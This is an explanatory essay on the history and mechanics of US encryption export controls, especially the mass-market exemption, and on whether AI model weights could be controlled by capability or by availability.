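# Mass-market exemptions in encryption export rules, and whether AI model weights could be classified by availability

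## Export licences, encryption strength and model weights

Export controls require people and companies to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control items with both civil and military uses. For decades the US government licensed encryption as a munition, but in the 1990s and 2000s it stopped requiring licences for most encryption products sold in ordinary shops, however strong the encryption.

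AI models raise a similar problem. A trained model is a large file that is easy to copy. Anyone can download some models, while developers guard others closely. A government that wants to control the dangerous ones can classify them by what they can do, or by who can already get them or something equally good. The US encryption rules are an example of the second approach, and they provide terms developed over thirty years.

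### From item to licence

An exporter needs five facts to work out its obligations, according to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does (financing a weapons programme, for instance). The exporter uses these facts to work through a fixed sequence of steps.

An exporter first has to determine whether the regulations cover the item at all. They cover nearly everything in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere, but BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes, among other things, most software and information that is already "published", a term with its own legal meaning. This is the broadest exclusion in the system. An American exporting published software still may not use it to support weapons proliferation, but has almost nothing else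 to check.

If the regulations cover the item, the exporter classifies it using BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Encryption software falls under 5D002, and encryption technology, which roughly means know-how, falls under 5E002. Companies may classify their own products or ask BIS, which must answer, but a company that misclassifies a product still needs any licence the correct classification requires. An item that the regulations cover but no entry describes is classified as EAR99. BIS says EAR99 items are often low-technology consumer goods, and that many of them need no licence.

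The exporter next checks the destination. Every entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and the exporter looks these up on the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with countries down one side and reasons across the top. An X in the cell means the export needs a licence. The entry for gravity meters, 6A007, lists three reasons (national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism), so an exporter checks three cells for each country. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are not on the chart because separate embargo rules govern them.

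Even where the chart has an X, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without an individual licence under stated conditions. Where the chart has no X, and nothing else forbids the sale, the exporter writes "NLR", for "no licence required", on the export filing. In practice, neither route requires an application. But an exception leaves the licence requirement in place, so a company that breaks one of the exception's conditions has exported without authority.

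Neither route frees an item from every restriction. The last seven of the EAR's ten general prohibitions concern conduct, such as dealing with people whom BIS has barred from trade or selling for a forbidden end use. These apply to every item the regulations cover, including EAR99 items, and licence exceptions generally do not lift them. Howard University's one-page *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) includes a check for these prohibitions on the way to "no licence required". Taking a product off the list therefore ends most of the paperwork but leaves some customers off limits, so its value depends on whether the seller knows who the customer is.

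### Source code, object code and the deemed export

Export rules treat source code and object code differently. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains that source code is the text a programmer writes, and that a program called a compiler turns it into object code, the instructions a processor runs. Anyone who knows the programming language can read and change source code, but finding out how object code works requires laborious reverse engineering. Most software that people buy is object code.

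An export can take place without anything crossing a border. Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. A release can happen through reading code on a screen or through conversation. If an engineer in California scrolls through controlled source code with a Brazilian colleague who is on a work visa, the engineer has exported it to Brazil. That requires a licence if sending the same code to Brazil would require one. Giving the colleague the compiled program is not a deemed export, because the definition expressly excludes object code.

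The rules define export separately for encryption software, as sending it out of the country or transferring it within the country to a foreign embassy or affiliate. For software in the controlled encryption category, export also includes posting the code on a website that people abroad can reach, unless whoever posts it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. The definition mostly concerns where copies can go, and has no clause covering a foreign colleague who reads the source code in the United States.

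### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble the message. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An eavesdropper who knows the method but lacks the key can try them all.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Each added bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work to find. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could crack a 40-bit message in about a month by the crudest method. The same machine would have needed about 5,500 years for a 56-bit message. Faster computers shorten both times by the same factor.

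This made key length attractive to regulators. It is a single number that a manufacturer can state on a form, and it has an exact relation to the amount of computation an attack requires, provided that the algorithm has no flaw that allows a shortcut. Choosing the number was harder. Forty bits, the limit for streamlined export approval in a 1992 deal between the government and the software maker RSA Data Security, was too weak to protect a company's product plans for long. Yet Diffie and Landau point out that even 40-bit encryption, spread over a few per cent of the world's messages, would have badly hampered American intelligence, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to sort messages worth recording from the rest. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

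### Weights, compute and access

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the first rule to put model weights on the control list, and it is the closest thing export law has to an official glossary for AI models. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Weights that are subject to the EAR and fit no other entry are therefore EAR99 by default, but the prohibitions on conduct still apply to them.

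A model has an architecture, which is the arrangement of its mathematical operations, and weights, which are the numbers that set how much each operation counts. Training adjusts the weights on vast amounts of data until the outputs, which are nearly meaningless at first, become useful. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so the weights are the part worth stealing.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. BIS set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach without a pause. BIS chose compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, but compute tracks performance less closely than key length tracks encryption strength. More compute tends to give a better model if the architecture stays the same, but architectures and methods change. BIS observed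 that developers of closed models were getting more capability from the same compute by using algorithms they kept private.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers or shares them with a few partners. Releasing the weights is hard to undo because nobody can recall the copies.

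Most people use closed models through an application programming interface (API). They send a request over the internet and get back the model's answer, but they don't receive the weights. The provider can refuse a request, keep a record of it or end the customer's access. The 2025 rule put no new restriction on API access.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change how it behaves, usually at a fraction of the original cost. A small company might fine-tune an open model to translate legal documents, but fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a weapon. BIS gave the ease of removing safeguards as one reason for controlling weights.

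In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up some of the other's abilities. The developer doesn't need the original weights, only enough outputs, which an API may provide.

The older software terms fit model weights rather badly. A weights file is as unreadable as object code, yet its owner can change what it does by fine-tuning, much as a programmer edits source code. In 2025, BIS instead listed weights as technology (the E in 4E091). This made them subject to the deemed-export rules, and BIS then had to waive the licence requirement for foreign staff of companies with headquarters in the United States or one of eighteen partner countries and territories.

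### Sorting by capability and sorting by availability

One hypothetical American product is a file-encryption program with a 128-bit key, sold in every electronics shop. Another is a communications system with a 56-bit key, which a contractor is building for a foreign interior ministry and will sell to nobody else.

Capability-based classification decides control by what an item can do. If the rule is that anything over 56 bits needs a licence, the shop program needs one, since its key takes 2⁷² times as much work to find as the ministry's. The ministry's system goes out freely. Availability-based classification decides control by who can already obtain the item or an equivalent, and it gives the opposite answers. The shop program needs no licence because refusing one would withhold nothing: the foreign buyer can send a friend to the shop. Refusing a licence for the ministry's system would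 withhold something, because there is nowhere else to get it. (The ministry might also need a licence simply because it is a government, but that is a control on the customer and would apply under either scheme.)

The two answers reflect two ideas of what a licence is for. Diffie and Landau write that under American munitions law, which governed most encryption until 1996, officials barred any export they judged militarily unwise, even if the buyer could get the same equipment elsewhere. Under the controls on dual-use goods, by contrast, officials weighed military value against foreign availability, meaning the presence of other suppliers ready to fill the gap.

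Retail sale also made licensing difficult, because a munitions licence had to name the final customer and manufacturers who sold through resellers often could not find out who that was. Encryption strength was a poor guide to military use, since a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can protect a top-secret message equally well. Officials had hoped to sort encryption by strength as one might sort guns by calibre, with small calibres for civilians and artillery for armies.

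Still, one clear advantage of a capability test is that it can identify a dangerous item before anyone else has it. An availability test doesn't measure danger, so the shop program would be just as free of controls if its encryption were the best in the world.

Among AI models, the counterpart of the shop program is a powerful open-weight model, and the counterpart of the ministry's system is a modest closed model trained for one foreign agency. A compute threshold would control the open model but not the closed one, and an availability test would do the reverse. BIS's 2025 rule combined the two by setting a compute threshold and then exempting published weights, along with closed models no more capable than the best published one. Availability also influenced the threshold itself. BIS left models below 10²⁶ operations uncontrolled, although it found some of their capabilities concerning,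 because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable ones.

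## How US encryption rules moved from key length to retail sale

From 1992 to 2002, the encryption rules also combined strength and availability. A program sold in shops got the lightest treatment only if its key was short. Officials raised the limit from 40 bits to 56 and then 64 before dropping it for mass-market products. BIS's summary of a later rule, *June 2010 Amendments to the Encryption Provisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (2010), describes mass-market products as those sold in large quantities and generally available to the public through common retail methods.

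The table compares two such programs, one with a 40-bit key and one with a 128-bit key. It leaves out exports to embargoed countries, which stayed under separate restrictions throughout.

| Date of change | 40-bit program | 128-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Streamlined approval | Individual munitions licence |
| 30 December 1996 | No individual licence after a one-time review | Commerce Department licence, unless the product had key recovery |
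| September and December 1998 | Unchanged | No individual licence for some customers, such as banks in listed countries |
| 14 January 2000 | No licence required after a one-time review | No individual licence after a review, but under a licence exception |
| 19 October 2000 | Notice to BIS only | As before, but with no 30-day wait for the EU and eight other countries |
| 6 June 2002 | Unchanged | No licence required after a 30-day review |
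| 3 October 2008 | Nothing to file | Unchanged |
| 25 June 2010 | Unchanged | For most products, a company registration and a yearly report |
| 20 September 2016 | Unchanged | For most products, a yearly report |
| 29 March 2021 | Unchanged | For most products, nothing to file |

### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, a company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad generally had to apply to the State Department for a munitions licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the department. Diffie and Landau write that approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would allow for buying a whole computer system. The 1992 deal with RSA Data Security gave 40-bit products a faster route, but only if they used one of two approved algorithms, both RSA trade secrets.

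The security agencies had a serious case for control, since widespread strong encryption would have hampered interception even more than 40-bit encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in 2002, gave the official reasons in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their plans, and hostile states could put it to military use. The bureau also responded to the objection that foreigners could make their own. It said more countries were learning how, but most were allies with similar concerns, and a core group of companies still supplied much of the world's encryption.

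The controls worked for a long time, partly because they affected what Americans could buy at home. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to Diffie and Landau, and making a second version with stronger encryption for the home market was expensive. The two versions had to work together, and foreign customers would know that they were getting the weaker one. Companies therefore had good reason to sell everyone the weak version. A determined buyer could find something stronger, but presumably most people used whatever came with the computer. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, yet they conclude that the policy held back the spread of encryption for forty of its fifty years.

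### The 1996 transfer and the 56-bit bargain

In the summer of 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study of encryption policy that Congress had requested. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members held security clearances, and its chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been deputy secretary of state in the Reagan administration. Many opponents of the controls expected the panel to side with the government.

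As Diffie and Landau recount, the panel concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harms, and that export policy was holding back strong encryption inside the United States. It recommended looser controls, particularly so that companies could easily export products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit algorithm. The government had adopted DES in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified information. The panel's conclusions carried extra weight because of its members' security clearances, since officials could not easily reply that the members had no access to secrets.

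The Clinton administration let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to key recovery. The rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), took effect on 30 December. A key-recovery product lets officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge, typically because someone else holds a spare key. Each company had to submit a plan for building or marketing such products, and the bureau renewed the permission every six months if the company was meeting the plan's milestones.

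On the same day, the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) transferred control of all cryptography, except items designed or adapted for military use, to the Commerce Department. Mass-market software with a 40-bit key needed a single review, which could take as little as seven days, and could then be exported on the same terms as other software sold in shops. Mass-market software with a longer key needed a licence for every destination except Canada, unless the product had key recovery or the company had promised to develop it.

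President Clinton's executive order moving encryption to Commerce ruled out consideration of foreign availability, meaning whether comparable products could be obtained abroad, which officials ordinarily weighed for dual-use goods. He determined that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not discuss the evidence publicly without revealing secrets. So from 1996 a product's own retail distribution could help its seller, but the existence of a foreign rival did not oblige officials to act. Nobody without a clearance could check the President's reasoning, though it would make some sense if most foreign customers were going to buy the American product despite the alternatives.

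Forty-five companies, groups and individuals commented on the rule. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), published on 22 September, records their complaints. Many found Commerce more demanding than the State Department had been. For example, an exporter licensed for thirty countries had to apply for a new licence to add another, whereas State had accepted a letter. Some commenters asked the bureau to consider foreign availability, as it did for other goods. The bureau agreed to accept letters but did not change its broader policy.

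Its one large concession on strength was to let companies sell general-purpose encryption of any key length, after a review, to banks and other financial institutions in listed countries for use in financial business. On 31 December BIS extended this approach to insurers, medical users and online merchants in a second rule with the same title, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998). Merchants could use the software to take orders and payments but not for general messaging, and the medical category excluded foreign drug manufacturers and military hospitals.

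The December rule also ended the bargain over key recovery. Companies no longer had to submit key recovery plans to export 56-bit products, and they could upgrade a reviewed 40-bit program sold in shops to 56 bits without another review. Diffie and Landau write that by then users around the world wanted 128-bit keys, and that very strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak encryption. If the stronger product costs the same, a limit on strength deprives every customer of better protection, including the many who are of no interest to an intelligence agency.

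### The Wassenaar dispute of 1998

American rules could not stop foreign companies from selling stronger products, so the administration turned to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members (33 states at the time) keep a common list of controlled arms and dual-use goods and apply it through their own laws. The list's General Software Note exempted mass-market software regardless of key length, so members could let their companies export any encryption software that was on general sale. But the 1996 US rule withheld this exemption from encryption software until BIS had reviewed the product.

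On 3 December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement moved encryption from the General Software Note to a new Cryptography Note, which exempted mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration described this as closing a loophole. The members also removed products with keys of 56 bits or less from the control list and extended the mass-market exemption to hardware.

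Two weeks later, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the technical design of the internet, protested together with the group that steers internet standards. In the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), they deplored the change as a new restriction on encryption software. They welcomed the increase from 40 bits to 64 in some cases but thought it far too small. Finding a 64-bit key takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as much work as finding a 40-bit key, but the two bodies estimated that, after a modest investment, a company or criminal organisation could still break a 64-bit key in less than a day for about $2,500. They cited a report from about three years earlier that put the minimum for long-term security at 90 bits.

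They also argued that weak encryption in one country endangers people elsewhere, because a site with strong encryption still has to communicate with sites that lack it. Small countries would suffer most, since they might have neither the expertise nor the customers to support their own encryption industry.

European officials rejected the charge. One diplomat, in IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact*, called it absurd to say the members had increased controls when they had freed mass-market software under 64 bits. Joachim Wahren, a German official, pointed out that publicly available software remained free of restrictions and that the other members had refused an American proposal on key recovery. But he conceded "a certain tightening" for software that was not public.

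Whether the change was a tightening depended on where the seller was. A company whose government had followed the General Software Note could previously have exported a 128-bit retail program freely, and now faced a limit. For that company, the IAB was right. An American company could expect a 64-bit limit in place of its own lower one, and hardware makers gained almost everywhere. The agreement also made the effect of retail sale depend on key length. Products below 56 bits needed no mass-market status, those between 56 and 64 bits were exempt if sold at retail, and those above 64 bits were not exempt even then.

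### Why the administration gave way in 1999

The agreement, which looked like a victory for the administration, did not constrain European policy for long. Each member applied the list at its own discretion, and some had never restricted encryption exports. Then a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a surveillance network that the United States and other English-speaking countries used to intercept commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying for business advantage. Governments that had disagreed about encryption now wanted to protect their own communications. Diffie and Landau date the split between European and American policy from this point.

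The commercial cost had also grown. In 1950 an export ban cost American companies little because they had few foreign customers for encryption products. By the 1990s most of their potential customers were abroad, European and Asian competitors were ready to supply them, and online shopping had made encryption a normal part of business. A company that could not offer good security risked losing the sale of a whole computer system.

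The prospect of a House vote pushed the administration to act. Since 1996, members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen the controls, called Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE), but never with enough votes to override a veto. In 1999 a SAFE bill cleared all five House committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the floor. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. This gave industry much of what it wanted and let officials write the conditions and alter them later, which would have been harder under a statute.

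Several other pressures pushed the same way. Volunteers around the world were writing open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, so foreign programmers could add encryption to an American program that had been exported without it. The government was losing a court case over whether publishing encryption code is protected speech. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers would not build in strong security while they could not export products that had it.

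Diffie and Landau say the policy also changed because intelligence agencies argued for controls less loudly. Officials who had to defend interception in public talked about criminals and terrorists, and their proposals came to suit the police, who need access to particular suspects' messages under a court order. The proposals became less useful to intelligence agencies, which wanted to sift foreign traffic in bulk. These causes are hard to rank. Trade and the internet explain why the policy was in trouble, but the progress of the SAFE bill best explains why it changed in September 1999.

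### The retail category

The Bureau of Export Administration published the new rules, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), on 14 January 2000. They let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers almost anywhere after a review. A company that had heard nothing 30 days after filing could begin selling to these customers. If the bureau accepted a product as "retail", a new category for widely available goods, the company could sell it to governments too. The bureau judged this by how the company sold the product and what buyers could do with it.

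The same rule brought the Wassenaar agreement into American law, which preserved a difference between strong and weak products. A reviewed mass-market product of up to 64 bits moved to a less restrictive entry on the control list, 5D992 for software, and needed no licence. A 128-bit program stayed in the stricter entry, 5D002, and was exported under a licence exception called ENC, subject to its conditions. Both programs could be sold in the same foreign shop, but the seller of the stronger one might have to report its exports afterwards, and a foreign company that built it into its own product generally remained subject to American rules.

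The government kept a technical review before sale, some reporting after export, and control over sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. Equipment for large communications networks could not qualify as retail, however many units a company sold. Diffie and Landau point out that national communication systems are the main target of American interception, and they call the result a clever compromise between business and intelligence. The government gave up control over products for individuals and small firms but kept it over the equipment that mattered most to the NSA.

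Outright refusals seem to have been rare already in fiscal year 2000, which ended that September. The Bureau of Export Administration processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption. It approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, denied nine, worth about $3 million, and returned the rest without a decision. Applications fell by 37 per cent from the year before, mainly because more products could use the licence exception. Under the January rule, the bureau also reviewed 1,077 products with keys longer than 64 bits and accepted 65 per cent of them as retail. The low number of denials does not prove that the controls were harmless, because companies that expected a refusal may never have applied.

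In June 2000 the European Union decided to lift controls on encryption exports among its members and to a group of close partners. This would have put American companies at a disadvantage in those markets, and the administration announced matching changes within weeks. The changes took effect on 19 October under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which has the same title as the January rule. Companies could now ship to the fifteen EU states and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia, as soon as they had filed for review, and the same terms applied to government and private customers there. Companies could also classify mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits themselves, as long as they sent the bureau a description, and did not have to wait for an answer.

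### The end of the 64-bit limit

The Wassenaar members later removed the key-length limit from the Cryptography Note. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) brought this change into American rules on 6 June of that year. For the first time, a mass-market product with a key longer than 64 bits could be classified under the less restrictive control entry and exported to most destinations without a licence. The company no longer had to report its exports. Foreign manufacturers also gained, because a product made abroad generally fell outside American rules if controlled American content made up no more than 25 per cent of it.

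That was less than nine months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the weeks after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg had called for new controls on encryption. Diffie and Landau write that neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea. They also found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks.

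In 2002, key length stopped determining whether a mass-market product could escape encryption controls, but it still determined how much the exporter had to do first. For a key of up to 64 bits, the company could ship after notifying BIS. For a longer key, it had to submit technical specifications and wait 30 days before shipping outside the EU and the eight other countries. It also had to send a copy to an encryption coordinator, an office that BIS's later rules list with an NSA e-mail address. The review was therefore useful even if BIS never refused anyone, because it gave the government a technical description of a product before the product spread.

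### From review to almost no paperwork

The US government removed the remaining requirements gradually. On 3 October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2008) ended notification for products in the lighter entries and abolished the licence exception for key recovery, which it called obsolete. Key length still mattered outside the mass market. For network equipment sold to foreign governments, BIS raised one of its thresholds from 64 bits to 80 instead of removing it.

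The larger change came on 25 June 2010, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped reviewing most mass-market products before export. Under its *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), a company registered once, received a number and could ship immediately. Each February, the company sent BIS a list of the products it had classified itself and exported the year before. BIS compared this to a bulk licence because it now authorised the company instead of each product. The agency could still ask for technical details, and a few categories still needed a 30-day review. BIS said it wanted to focus on more sensitive products and keep American encryption competitive.

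The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the registration on 20 September 2016, as the National Law Review's *BIS Updates EAR to Implement Wassenaar Changes to Encryption Controls and Others* reported. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) took publicly available encryption source code, and the object code made from it, outside the EAR once someone had notified the government where to find it. That year's changes were more than minor for software that anyone could download, although BIS called them a "minor relaxation", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Issues Changes to US Encryption Related Export Controls*.

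On 29 March 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped requiring yearly reports for most mass-market products and notices for most public source code (*Export Administration Regulations*, 2021). It expected yearly reports to fall by 60 per cent and source code notices by 80 per cent. The estimate for yearly reports was 60 per cent because three-quarters of them covered only mass-market products, and BIS estimated that 80 per cent of those products used standard cryptography.

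The main exception was for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. A company that sells a program with a standard algorithm and a 256-bit key in ordinary shops usually has nothing to file. If the program uses a secret algorithm that the company designed itself, the company must submit the program to BIS and wait 30 days, even if the key is only 128 bits long.

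## The mass-market test and what it releases

An encryption product is exempt from the stricter control entries if it meets the Cryptography Note. In 2001, the Note in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* set five conditions, one of which limited symmetric keys to 64 bits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that condition in 2002 and kept the other four, none of which depends on the strength of the encryption. Canada's copy of the Note still has the word "Deleted" in place of the key-length condition. The regulations did not define "mass market", as BIS noted in *Encryption Simplification* (2008), so in practice a mass-market product is one that meets the Note.

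### The four conditions

The 2002 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a product to meet all of these conditions:

1. Sellers offer it to the public "without restriction, from stock at retail selling points", whether over the counter, by mail order, electronically or by telephone.
2. The user cannot easily change the encryption.
3. It is "designed for installation by the user without further substantial support by the supplier".
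4. The company will give the authorities details on request, when they need them to check the other conditions.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement share this text, and some have explained it at length. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit did so in *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018), and Global Affairs Canada in *Export permits for cryptographic items*. Neither explanation binds BIS, but both show how officials apply words that BIS has mostly not explained.

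One sales channel is enough. Canadian officials take "without restriction" to mean that the seller does not consider who the buyer is. In their example, a company offers its business customers a free add-on program for download, but first verifies each customer's completed form. The program fails the test because the check restricts who can have it. A standard licence agreement, by contrast, does not necessarily disqualify a product in Britain.

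A product sold "from stock" can have ordinary options, such as a choice of memory in a laptop, but it cannot be made for one customer. British officials compare choosing such options to choosing the colour of a car, as opposed to ordering a specially designed engine.

By 2018 the Wassenaar text also had a note explaining the retail condition. The item must be "of potential interest to a wide range of individuals and businesses", and buyers must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller, though a simple price enquiry does not count as consulting. Software that interests only telecoms engineers would generally fail, even if anyone could order it. A general-purpose tablet marketed to doctors could pass, because people in other lines of work could use it too.

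The same note lets officials consider the quantity sold, the price, the skill a user needs, the typical customers and any practice of excluding buyers. It sets no threshold for any of these, and neither Britain nor Canada treats a high price as disqualifying in itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Mass market (Section 740.17)*, accepts that a product sold only to businesses can qualify as mass-market, but Canadian officials count large enterprises as specialised users rather than the general public.

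The second condition allows users to switch the encryption on and off or pick an algorithm from a preset list. Source code normally fails this condition, as does a product whose users can add or edit algorithms.

British officials apply the installation condition by asking whether a member of the public could install the product, rather than someone in a large organisation's IT department. The product can come with printed instructions, a helpline and an optional visit from the shop. It probably fails if only the supplier's technician can install it, if the instructions are written for specialists, or if it needs unusual cooling or power. Canadian officials add that telephone switches normally fail because the user is the person making the call, who could not install a switch.

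The disclosure condition only requires the company to help officials check whether the product is on open sale, whether users can install it and whether they can alter its encryption. If the product meets the other conditions, this one doesn't entitle officials to refuse it because they think it is too strong.

The 2018 British text keeps all four conditions and adds a separate route for components of mass-market products, such as a wifi chip for an existing tablet. The component's main purpose must not be information security, it must not change the tablet's encryption, and its maker must not tailor it to a customer's specification. BIS applies similar requirements to components. The retail condition has hardly changed anywhere. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Information Security* list uses the same wording for it as BIS did in 2002.

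### A browser in the 2002 procedure

Suppose an American company wanted to export a web browser with 128-bit encryption in the summer of 2002. BIS had named browsers among its examples of mass-market products, so the company could expect its browser to pass the mass-market test. People could buy the browser in a shop or download it, and could install it themselves, but they could not rewrite its encryption.

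The company first filled in BIS's general application form. It marked the box for classification requests, because the form had no box for encryption reviews, and wrote "Mass market encryption" in the box for special purposes. It explained how the browser met the Note. It also answered a technical questionnaire about the browser's algorithms, key lengths and communication protocols, and about how the design stopped users from modifying the encryption. A company that had invented its own algorithm had to supply the source code for it.

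For sales outside the European Union and eight other countries, the company had to wait 30 days after BIS registered its request, not counting days when BIS had the request on hold. It could then ship unless BIS had told it otherwise.

After a successful review, BIS confirmed in writing that the browser had moved from entry 5D002 to 5D992. Hardware moved from 5A002 to 5A992 in the same way. Reclassification removed two reasons for control, national security and a special one for encryption items, and left only anti-terrorism. Exports to most destinations then needed no licence under the country chart.

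If BIS had found that the browser did not qualify, it would have considered the browser for licence exception ENC, under which the company might have had to report its sales twice a year, including the names and addresses of its resellers. Sellers of mass-market products did not have to file these reports. They could also issue patches and new versions without another review, as long as the encryption stayed the same.

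BIS also decided that a company did not "know" of a prohibited export merely by posting mass-market software where anyone could download it, and that the posting was not one of the warning signs that oblige a seller to make enquiries about a customer. This mattered because the prohibitions on certain customers and uses still applied to the browser. A company could break them by ignoring what it knew about a named buyer, but it knew very little about people who used a public download page.

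### What self-classification replaced

Today, the maker of a similar browser decides that it meets the Note and assigns 5D992 itself. Self-classification has replaced the application, the 30-day wait and the written confirmation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption FAQs* (2017), shops and other resellers can rely on the maker's classification.

Components reached this point later than finished products. *Mass Market (742.15)*, a BIS chart of the system introduced in 2010, shows that mass-market chips, encryption libraries and toolkits still required a 30-day wait. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) describes the amendments that eased the rules for components. Under the regulations as of April 2024, makers classify mass-market components themselves and list them in a yearly report. Companies must also keep records of exports that need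 no report, and BIS may ask to see them.

### What stayed controlled

The anti-terrorism controls still required a licence for some countries. In 2002 the embargoed and designated countries were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and the restrictions also covered people and organisations under sanctions. The browser needed a licence for these destinations no matter how widely it was sold elsewhere. This part of the control does not depend on availability, because it applied even though a traveller could carry in a copy from a shop in a neighbouring country.

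Encryption technology also stayed controlled. The Note applies to hardware and software, so a company could sell a finished program freely and still need permission to share the know-how behind it. In 2002, technology in entry 5E002 generally needed a licence for any customer outside the European Union and the eight other countries, unless the customer was an American company's own subsidiary. British officials justify this kind of limit by saying that technology is generally not confined to the mass-market product it was used in. For example, an engineer who has learned how to build the encryption in a program sold in shops might use the same knowledge in a military radio.

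Products with an open cryptographic interface, which roughly means that customers can add their own encryption, faced the same geographical limit. A reviewer can assess the encryption that comes with such a product but not whatever a customer adds later. A similar limit still applies under licence exception ENC, which covers these products only for customers located or headquartered in listed partner countries.

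BIS also excludes some products, such as large network equipment and digital forensics tools, because of what they do. Passing the test releases a product only from the encryption controls. The British notice lists graphics cards for home computers among products that the Note commonly releases, but a graphics card can also be a powerful AI processor. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the US control list, has a separate subentry for mass-market hardware that also meets the performance thresholds for advanced chips, so being available to anyone does not by itself free such hardware from control.

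### A tender and an app with no customers

A private telephone company in Brazil invites bids for a system to encrypt traffic between its exchanges. An American supplier wins, adapts its equipment to the company's network and sends engineers to install it. The system uses the same standard algorithm and 128-bit key length as the browser.

It nevertheless fails the test. The supplier does not sell it from stock, nobody can find out the price without negotiating, few people would want one, and a member of the public could not install it. The system probably would not qualify however the supplier sold it, because BIS excludes equipment that carries at least 250 megabits a second of encrypted traffic over a wide-area network with keys longer than 80 bits.

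The system therefore stays in 5A002, but the supplier can still export it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that licence exception ENC has no "unexportable" level of encryption. The supplier can file a classification request, wait 30 days, ship to the telephone company and then report the sale. If the buyer were a Brazilian ministry and the supplier had customised the system for it, the supplier would need a licence. So failing the mass-market test mostly means that the government learns who the customers are and can refuse sales to the more sensitive ones.

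Suppose a small American company has written a messaging app with a 256-bit key. The app will go on sale next month in the usual online stores, at a fixed price, to anyone who wants it. It has no users yet.

Canadian officials normally treat a product as eligible if it meets every condition except the retail launch, even during testing or the first limited production, once the design of its encryption is final. The American procedure of 2002 also allowed an early decision. A company had to file before exporting under the mass-market provisions, and the Note did not require it to sell a certain number of copies first.

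The mass-market test therefore depends on how a seller offers a product. BIS describes some encryption items as moving to the less restrictive entries "based on the way they are sold". Sales figures can serve as evidence. BIS considers the quantity sold, and Canadian officials ask applicants roughly how many copies they have sold in North America. But the test doesn't require any particular number of copies, so the messaging app can pass before any are in circulation. The add-on program would still fail if a million customers had completed its verified form.

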